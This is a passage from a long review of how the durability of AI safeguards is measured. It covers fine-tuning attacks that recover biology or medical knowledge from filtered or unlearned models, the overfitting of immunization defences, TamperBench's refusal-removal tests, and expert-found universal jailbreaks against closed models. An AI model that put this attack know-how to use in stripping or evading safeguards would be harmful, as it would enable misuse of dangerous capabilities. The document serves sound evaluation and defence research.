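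O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. Their 10,000-step attack went through 24,453 scientific papers twice, or about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones. The filtered models resisted the attack better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking.

The filtered models were still resisting when the attack ended, so the experiment shows only that recovery takes more than 305 million tokens with those settings. That is about 0.055% of the original training text, so the attack used about a fifteenth as much compute as the filter's classifier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

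Shilov and colleagues attacked each restricted model by fine-tuning it on a half-and-half mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unrestricted model. They also attacked a model unlearned with RMU. The table counts only the biology tokens in the attacks.

| Restriction | Biology tokens per step | Steps | Biology tokens in total | Share of original training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
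| O'Brien and colleagues' filters (not recovered) | about 30,000 | 10,000 | 305 million | 0.055% |
| RMU | 260,000 | 50 | 13 million | 0.35% |
| Filter out biology | 260,000 | 325 | 85 million | 2.3% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 260,000 | 350 | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Selective gradient masking | 260,000 | 350 | 92 million | 2.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues' attack used almost 30 times as many steps as the attack that undid gradient masking, but only about three times as many biology tokens. As a share of the original training text, its token count was about 45 times smaller. Step counts are therefore useful only for comparisons within one experiment, such as Shilov and colleagues' finding that gradient masking took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU.

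A full learning curve, which plots the model's performance against the amount of fine-tuning, is more informative than any single count. The fine-tuning needed for recovery is the amount at which the curve crosses a chosen threshold, and a different threshold can change which restriction looks best. Gradient masking kept biology performance lower than the strict filter did for the first 150 steps. This advantage then disappeared, and both models reached the threshold at 350 steps.

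*SOPHON* used training from scratch as its standard, and a rough version of that comparison is possible here. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion Wikipedia tokens, or about 137 million. The model with gradient masking needed about two-thirds of that amount to recover, which is not far from learning the subject again. The RMU model needed about a tenth, which suggests that it still had most of its knowledge of biology.

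### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slowed their largest model down 7,000-fold on medicine. This figure compares training compute and does not measure the compute an attacker would need to recover the model's medical ability. They trained unfiltered models of different sizes and plotted each one's error on medical text against its training compute, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. From the plot, they read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would make the same error as the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights. That was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered model.

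The filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as a much smaller, barely trained model. This slowdown is the same kind of measurement as Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty, expressed differently. A k-fold slowdown is a penalty of 1 − 1/k, so a 7,000-fold slowdown is a penalty of 99.986%, and their 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown. The subjects and models differ too much for these figures to show which method is better.

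Large slowdowns are also sensitive to the exact slope of the curve. If error falls as C^(−β), the slowdown is

> (error of the filtered model / error of the unfiltered model)^(1/β)

where both models have used the same compute. Suppose that β is 0.10. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means that the filtered model's error is about 2.4 times as high. If β were 0.11 instead, the same errors would give a slowdown of only about 3,100. (These values of β are invented.) In addition, the models in the main experiment ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which corresponds to about a 900-fold range in compute. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to depend on extending the line beyond the smallest model.

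Rathi and Radford measured recovery in a separate experiment by fine-tuning the restricted models on medical text until those models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The table gives both results for the largest models.

| Filter | Slowdown on medicine | Medical tokens to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | about 30-fold | 1.5 times |
| Individual tokens, with a placeholder | more than 7,000-fold | 13 times |

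Filtering tokens instead of documents increased the slowdown more than 200-fold, but it raised the amount of text an attacker would need only about ninefold, which is still a valuable improvement. As models grew, the slowdown increased, while the fine-tuning needed to recover the capability fell as a share of the original training compute. A developer who quoted the 7,000-fold figure as protection against retraining would greatly overstate that protection.

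### Unequal starting points

A model that starts further behind takes longer to catch up, even if it learns just as fast. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, illustrate this with a model that has only one weight. If its error at the start of the attack is L₀, the number of steps it takes to get down to an error of ε is

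> log(L₀/ε) / (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up

where γ is the size of each training step. With γ and ε both at 0.01, a model that starts with an error of 0.02 recovers in 35 steps, and one that starts at 0.32 takes 173. Someone who looked only at the number of steps might conclude that the second model was much harder to teach. In fact, the error shrinks by about 2% per step in both.

The attacker has to run the extra steps, so they should count towards the recovery cost. But they are not evidence that the model learns more slowly, since better attack data or a good prompt might remove the head start with little compute.

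Subtracting the starting score creates a different problem. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They reported how much accuracy rose. The table shows four of their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts some of the model's internal outputs. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make unlearning harder to reverse.

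| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

RMU with both additions has a smaller rise than MLP Breaking with CIR, but it leaves the attacker with a better model (43.3% against 37.2%). The rise is smaller partly because RMU removed less to begin with. MLP Breaking with both additions is best on either measure. Xiao and colleagues publish all three numbers, so readers can see the difference.

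Rathi and Radford's RMU models began the attack with much higher error than their filtered models and still recovered first, so the filtered models' advantage did not come from a worse start. The evidence for gradient masking is weaker, because its model was also slightly worse at general knowledge. To check whether this mattered, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general knowledge. In the later stages of the attack, the gradient-masking model recovered along the same curve as the model with only biology filtered out. Its apparent advantage over that filter may therefore come from being a slightly weaker model overall.

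### Changes that disappear in rounding

Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones, which take up half the space. Proud and Fram studied a common 16-bit format called bf16. Converting to bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can store, so a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight can vanish. Near 0.0123, for example, the available values are about 0.00006 apart. If a weight is stored at one of these values, rounding erases an added 0.00001 but not an added 0.0001.

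Proud and Fram used two unlearning methods in early attempts to remove Perl from a model, then measured how much less likely it had become to write correct programs. The drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit version during training. A developer who tested only the 32-bit version would have overestimated the restriction's effect.

They then took a model that had lost much of its Perl and tried to restore it, with 20 combinations of training speed and number of examples. In the gentlest attack, which used eight examples, 82% of the recovery disappeared when they tested the model in 16-bit form. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 51% to 107%. (A figure above 100% means that the attacked model did slightly worse than before the attack.)

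Rounding does not protect a model, however. Faster training changes the weights more, and at the higher training speeds almost all of the measured recovery survived rounding. An attacker can also keep the 32-bit weights. A tester who tries only attacks at low training speeds, and sees them fail in 16-bit form, could wrongly conclude that the model resists fine-tuning.

Testers need to run a model to see how it behaves, because counting its changed weights can mislead them. In another experiment, Proud and Fram removed refusals from a small model by fine-tuning it, then saved the result in 16-bit form. Rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes to the weights, but the number of harmful requests the model answered changed by at most eight out of 200. The saved versions also used 16-bit arithmetic, so the stored weights alone may not explain every difference. This matters little in practice,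 because testers can run the model in the same form that users and attackers will.

### Removed information and slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a model with no information about a subject need not take long to learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing does not help you predict another.

One of their examples is a model with two weights, a and b, that receives an input X, either +1 or −1, and outputs abX. The forbidden task is to output X. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about X. The error is ½(ab − 1)², and training changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error.

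- With a = 0 and b = 1, the error falls as a increases. One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then does the task perfectly.
- With a = 0 and b = 0, a small change to either weight alone has no effect on the output. Ordinary training never gets started.

The two models give identical outputs and contain no information about the answer, but one recovers in a single step and the other never does. Their resistance depends on how the weights are arranged, which measuring information does not capture.

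The same thing can happen after perfect data filtering. The model contains no information about the documents the developer removed, but it may have learned so much related biology that it needs very little extra training.

Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on the 6.9-billion-weight models from O'Brien and colleagues. They rewrote the weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so that each model should give the same answers as before but learn at a different speed. They then fine-tuned the models on biology questions from WMDP for 293 steps and compared scores on the training questions with scores on held-out questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

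| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions | Typical steps to first reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model, which was trained on all the biology text, could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that a developer has removed knowledge.

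An experiment with a small language model, BERT-Tiny, supports the same conclusion. The model took about 252 steps to recover a task it had unlearned, while a version that had never learned the task took about 75 to learn it. Unlearning had apparently made the model harder to train. In one run, rewriting the unlearned model's weights cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25.

Rosati and colleagues go too far in calling O'Brien and colleagues' resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. On the held-back questions, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, down from nearly 15, though three runs are too few to show whether the remaining gap is real. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps, and the mathematical result about rewriting applies exactly only to the simplest training algorithm. Elsewhere,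 Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to guarantees and accept that filtering can still slow an attacker. Testers have to measure how much it slows a particular attacker, and the result depends heavily on which attacks they try.

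## Adversaries the benchmark did not anticipate

How long a restriction lasts depends on who is attacking it, so a useful test begins with a description of the attacker. Researchers call this a threat model. It has four main parts:

- **Access:** whether the attacker can only send prompts, can fine-tune the model through a company's service, or has the weights.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the restriction, from nothing to the full published method.
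- **Data:** what text or images the attacker has for retraining the model.
- **Budget:** how much compute, money and time the attacker can spend, and how many attempts that allows.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares threat models to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" needs similar limits before anyone can test it.

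A fixed adversary follows a procedure that the testers chose without regard to the restriction, while an adaptive adversary knows about the restriction and adjusts to it. The simplest way to adapt is to try many settings and keep whichever works best, which takes no understanding of the restriction. A more skilled adversary studies how the restriction works and looks for something it doesn't cover.

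Extra knowledge or data can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. So if a better-equipped attacker does worse in a test, the testers probably haven't found that attacker's best approach.

### Overfitting to a simulated attacker

Many immunization methods, including SOPHON, practise against a simulated attacker. In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that keep the model useful and make

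> L(A(θ; D))

as large as possible. D is the simulated attacker's data, A is the fine-tuning procedure, and L is the error that the fine-tuned model makes on the restricted task. After release, a real attacker uses other data D′ and another procedure A′, so the error that matters is L(A′(θ; D′)). The defender never trained the model to make that error large. It will be large only if the resistance carries over.

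There is good reason to doubt that a model trained to resist one simulated attacker will resist others. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in steps, each following the slope of the error at that point. A defender can make the slope flat or misleading along the path the simulated attacker takes. But an attacker who takes larger steps, uses different examples or starts from slightly different weights will follow another path, which the defender may never have checked.

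Mathematical arguments for immunization can also promise too much. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* relied on a standard result about training:

> (distance to the attacker's goal after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (distance at the start)²

Here κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the error. If the defender raises κ from 100 to 10,000, the right-hand side after 100 steps rises from 37% to 99% of its starting value. This does not guarantee a slower attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that the inequality gives only the greatest distance that could remain, and the attacker may be much closer. Progress also depends on how steep the error is near the released weights. The paper's method, BECON, is therefore designed to put the model on a plateau, where the harmful error barely changes in any direction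 the attacker is likely to step.

### The first durability claims

In 2024, two well-known papers claimed durable protection for open-weight language models. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper, whose method combines unlearning with training against simulated fine-tuning, reported resistance to up to 5,000 training steps in tests against 28 "adversaries". Qi and colleagues retested both released models, mostly within the limits set by the original papers.

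They first repeated the original attacks with the original code and settings. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so they ran each attack five times. (The original RepNoise test had switched this randomness off.) Before the attacks, the TAR model scored near chance (25%) on WMDP's biology questions. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the model scored above 60% in the best of five attempts for each attack, close to its score before unlearning. RepNoise also failed at two of the three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights), where the most successful attempt left the model about as harmful as one with no protection.

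The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so the developers had reported real results but had not repeated the attacks enough. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

Other small changes mattered too. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used one. An earlier version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test. Without retraining the model, they got a score above 45% by putting the same questions in its usual chat format and having people or GPT-4o read its written answers. The second version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

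Both models also recovered much of the restricted ability after fine-tuning on data that shouldn't have taught it to them, so the knowledge was probably still there. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough, while the TAR model was fine-tuned on text that its developers had meant it to keep. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection came largely from fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, which is a much weaker obstacle than missing knowledge.

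TAR was tested against 28 adversaries, but in the biology experiments 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, so the test was less broad than it sounds. TAR's main result was the average over all 28, even though one of them had largely broken the defence in the developers' own experiments.

Casper and colleagues see this pattern across the field. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred steps. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with both figures in steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps, so part of the gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. That cannot explain the gap for TAR, whose developers counted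 in steps.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test different models and defences against the same attacks. They assume the attacker has the weights and wants to remove the model's refusals. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which included a published defence, against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to represent accidents. Six use harmful data in various forms. The ninth changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

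For each pair of model and tampering method, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most harm, for a total of more than 7,500 trials. This is a reasonable budget for a real attacker, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An automatic grader scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this rule, the search can pick a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% originally. Such a model would probably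 be of little use to anyone planning misuse.

Some trials will have passed or failed the rule by luck. Hossain and colleagues used 560 exam questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the rule allows.

Even so, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One kind of tampering did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, but its average score was 0.84, barely above the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. A developer who blocked only that kind would therefore gain very little.

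The published defences helped less than their own papers suggest. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which is useful against accidents, but its worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. This damage doesn't count under the 10% rule, which compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering, so testers have to measure it separately.

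Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned the settings of two of these defences against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, one of the two, Booster, lowered the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. A company that runs a fine-tuning service and screens its customers' data might reasonably want the tuned version of Booster, but it would offer almost no benefit to someone releasing the weights.

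TamperBench leaves some important questions open. Preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, but covered only one or two kinds of tampering. The grader rewards convincing answers but does not establish that they are correct. The experiments cover only defences that make a model refuse, so they provide little evidence about data filtering, where the attacker has to teach the model something new.

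### Immunization against a different attacker

In November 2026, Li and colleagues (not the group that made WMDP) published a direct test of whether immunization overfits. They took each immunized model as its developers had made it and changed one part of the attack at a time, either the data, the fine-tuning settings or the starting weights. In the last case, they rewrote the weights without changing the model's outputs, much as Rosati and colleagues did with filtered language models.

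They measured how much protection was left with

> 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

where U₀ is how well the attacker's task goes with an unprotected model and U₁ is how well it goes with the immunized one. A score of 20 means that the attacker ends up 20% worse off because of the immunization. Zero means no protection, and a negative score means that the immunized model was easier to adapt than the original.

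Two of the methods, IMMA and CLAMP, had to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from learning an artist's style. The table shows how much protection remained against the attacker the developers had anticipated, and the lowest score when Li and colleagues changed the attack.

| Style | IMMA, anticipated | IMMA, lowest | CLAMP, anticipated | CLAMP, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh | 17.6 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 5.3 |
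| Tyler Edlin | 18.6 | 4.0 | 40.1 | 6.7 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8 | 3.9 | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | −1.5 | 37.2 | 16.9 |

The lowest scores are noisy, and one of them (CLAMP on Edlin) varied by about 12 points between runs. But the averages over the five styles also fell sharply. Changing the learning rate alone cut IMMA's average from 20.0 to 3.5 and CLAMP's from 29.5 to 9.2. Li and colleagues compared each immunized model with an unprotected one fine-tuned at the same rate, so the drop is not just the new rate's general effect on fine-tuning.

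The experiment also roughly shows how much the attacker's knowledge mattered. Small random changes to the training pictures lowered IMMA's average from 20.0 to 16.3. Changes of the same size, chosen using the model's weights, lowered it to 12.6. Rewording the captions, which required no knowledge of the weights, lowered it to 9.1. IMMA therefore lost much of its protection against attackers who were not especially skilled but did something the benchmark had not anticipated.

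MIMA, a third method, protects several styles at once. Its average score across four groups of artists fell from 20.8 to 8.2 with reworded captions and to −5.3 with a different learning rate.

For image classification, Li and colleagues tested CLAMP and a fourth method, CondNum, which is based on the condition number. The attacker trained a new last layer on top of the immunized model. The table shows how much protection remained when the attacker used the model's weights to alter the training images.

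| Task | CondNum | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | −2.3 | 17.0 |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | −1.4 | 4.8 |
| Vehicles photographed by the public (VMMRdb-196) | 26.6 | −8.8 |

On dishes and flowers, CondNum had provided little protection even against the anticipated attacker, scoring 4.7 and 5.6, while CLAMP had scored 5.2 and 20.6. Each method kept substantial protection on a different one of the two car tasks, so a developer could not have relied on either. The −8.8 probably reflects a gap of about half a percentage point, because the unprotected model got only 5.3% of those vehicles right in the ordinary test. Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three language models and report that changing the attack weakened its protection there too.

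Li and colleagues tried to protect a model against a wider range of attackers by immunizing it with IMMA on five different captions. Protection against reworded captions then averaged 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary version, so the extra captions didn't measurably help. Matching the attacker's learning rate during immunization did not restore the protection either. Both are simple changes to existing methods, so their failure doesn't show that no method could work. The main experiments also used old, fairly small models, and programs measured how similar the pictures were, so the scores may not match what an artist would notice.

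### Non-transferable learning

Non-transferable learning, a neighbouring field, has the same problem. It trains a model to do well on one kind of data, the source domain, and badly on another, the target domain. Its basic objective is the error on the source minus λ times the error on the target, which has the same form as the unlearning objective L_r − λL_f. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a 2025 survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu, found that most methods had never been tested against an attacker with labelled target data.

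They tested five methods against 15 attacks, grouped by the data the attacker has. The table shows the model's accuracy in the target domain under the most successful attack in each group. The two domains are collections of everyday pictures (CIFAR and STL). An ordinary model trained only on the source domain scores 65.7% on the target.

| Method | No attack | Source data only | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
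|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

The second column depends almost entirely on one attack. Four of the five source-data attacks were ordinary fine-tuning, and they left three of the methods at about 10% or 11%. The fifth, which researchers designed to attack non-transferable models, did the most damage to every method. For CUTI-domain, the average over the five attacks is about 21% and the maximum is 61%.

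An attacker with labelled data can ignore the labels, so CUTI-domain's true worst case against such an attacker must be at least the 63.8% found without labels. The 15.9% reported for labelled data reflects only the four basic kinds of fine-tuning that Hong and colleagues tried in that setting. Their fixed attacks can show that a method fails, but the low figures in the table are poor evidence that one works.

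SOPHON's 72.9% is much higher than the 14.3% that its developers reported on CIFAR-10 with their standard training algorithm, but the two tests are not equivalent. The benchmark's source and target contain the same kinds of object, whereas SOPHON's developers aimed to block new tasks. The benchmark's version of SOPHON also started out worse, with 24.8% on the target before any attack.

### The defenders' replies

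Some developers of restrictions now test against more varied attackers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports BECON's results for training on harmful data alone, at six learning rates and six training lengths. The table shows the percentage of replies that a moderation model flagged as harmful after different numbers of passes through that data.

| Method | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
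|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON is clearly the best of the three against a short attack, but by 100 passes all three are within about three points of each other. The result also depends on the learning rate. BECON's score was about 1% at the two slowest rates and about 55% at the two fastest, where it did no better than the others. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The full range of results shows this, whereas a paper that stopped at 10 passes could have claimed near-complete protection.

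The developers also added BECON to NPO, an unlearning method, and tried to restore a model's WMDP biology knowledge. After a very small attack, fine-tuning on 60 examples, the model with NPO alone answered 63% of the questions correctly, while the model with both NPO and BECON answered 36% correctly. In their tables, the developers varied learning rate and training length one at a time, and they did not include an attacker who had studied how BECON works in any of these experiments.

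Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) did test such an attacker in *RepSelect*. They argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes parts of the model's internal activity that forbidden text shares with ordinary text, and fine-tuning changes those parts back. In one analysis, 33% to 41% of the weight changes they examined fell in these shared parts, both for an attacker and for four earlier unlearning methods. The share was about 6% for RepSelect, which is designed to avoid them.

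In the main tests, with three models and five datasets, RepSelect reduced the probability of forbidden answers, measured after fine-tuning, 4 to 40 times as much as the best earlier method did. The adaptive attacker knew about RepSelect and aimed fine-tuning at the directions RepSelect had changed. The table shows the probability, per word fragment, that the model assigned to forbidden answers. Lower is better for the defender.

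| Model and subject | No attack | Standard fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

Sondej and colleagues found that an adaptive attack did worse than standard fine-tuning, and conclude that knowing about the defence gives an attacker no advantage. But an informed attacker can always fall back on standard fine-tuning, so the result shows only that this particular attack was a poor one. They tested the attack on two models and two datasets, with attack settings reused from the standard test, and they invite other researchers to design more adaptive attacks.

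Results also depend on how many attempts each side gets. Sondej and colleagues tuned RepSelect and the earlier methods over 30 trials each, choosing the settings that did best after the fine-tuning attack. The comparison between methods is fair because all of them had this advantage. But the defender searched for good settings and the attacker did not, which is the reverse of TamperBench.

On the animal-abuse results, Sondej and colleagues note that a 13% reduction in probability per word fragment compounds, so a 50-fragment answer keeps only about 0.1% of its original probability. That figure applies to one exact answer. A model can usually express the same harmful content in many other ways, and the figure doesn't show that all of them have become unlikely.

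A third reply concerns the attacker's data. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from learning facts about invented authors. Like TamperBench, they count an attack as successful only if the model gains the forbidden ability and stays useful. Their method, GSU, trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text, finds the internal channels that respond most, and adjusts the original so that those channels learn less.

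They ran the experiment twice, once with the attacker using the same facts the defender had used and once with different facts about the same authors. The table shows how much of the answers the models could reproduce after five passes of fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | GSU, same facts | GSU, different facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
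| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 9.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 45.1% | 92.9% |

GSU cut the result by roughly half or more when the attacker had the defender's own data. When the attacker used different facts, most of the benefit disappeared, and two of the six models showed no benefit at all. This is probably the clearest published example of a language-model defence overfitting to its training data, and it is visible only because the developers kept the defender's facts separate from the attacker's.

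GSU did better on WMDP, where the attacker again had different documents. After 125 training steps, the model with GSU scored 34.1% on biology, compared with 65.4% with no defence. RMU, a 2024 method, scored 34.8%, so almost all of that improvement was already available. The main tests used only one kind of fine-tuning. For the invented authors, the developers chose the attack's learning rate on the undefended model and used it against every defence, so no attacker searched for the settings that would work best against GSU.

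## Skilled people against deployed models

Someone attacking a closed model can only send prompts and read the replies, whereas an attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it in private. After a refusal, the attacker of a closed model may not know whether it came from the model or a filter, and the developer can change either one overnight.

The usual attack on a closed model is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for most requests in a domain. It is more dangerous than an ordinary one because someone planning misuse has many questions and would otherwise need a new trick for each. (Organizations define "universal" differently, as described below.)

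Testers report how many hours a skilled person took to find a jailbreak, or how much an automated search cost, because they can't measure this kind of attack in training steps. These figures go out of date faster than those for open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak after learning of it. OpenAI, for example, checks its new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Until the developer finds out, however, other people may be able to use in a minute a jailbreak that an expert took a day to find.

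### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models and often works with their developers. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

The time needed to find a jailbreak had risen, at least for some systems. AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but it took them 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

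The first jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the second required the experts to invent something new. The 40-fold increase may therefore reflect the developer fixing known weaknesses more than the difficulty of finding new ones. Fixing them is still useful, because many attackers rely on published methods, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

A single measured time per system also allows only a very rough comparison. If finding a jailbreak is like waiting for a random event, the times for two equally secure systems would differ at least 40-fold in about 5% of such comparisons. The second system was probably harder to break, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 40-fold.

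Differences between domains were nearly as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. AISI says this is likely because companies often build monitors for one category of misuse that don't protect the others, and because strict rules are easier to impose on subjects with few harmless uses. Even within one category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

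More capable models were not reliably more secure. In data from a public attack competition, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in security mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

AISI's newer results concern particular attacks and models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, the number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards will become a less useful measure, because attackers could pay for computing instead.

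OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The jailbreak got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before those updates. OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with known attacks, but not how long a new one would take to develop.

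Official testers sometimes have access that outsiders lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving AISI and its American counterpart early versions of its classifiers. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the system. Such access helps testers find problems, but the hours they take probably understate what an outsider would need, so reports of expert time should say what access the experts had.

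### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert testing is expensive, and its results are hard to reproduce because another expert might take twice as long. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built an automated test that they could run on every model. They described it in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The main comparison covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

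The test uses 360 harmful requests, which Timm and colleagues call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical information that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose. Outside specialists reviewed these and agreed less about those in chemistry and explosives, where more of the information also has legitimate uses. The other half are less technical but make the harmful aim obvious.

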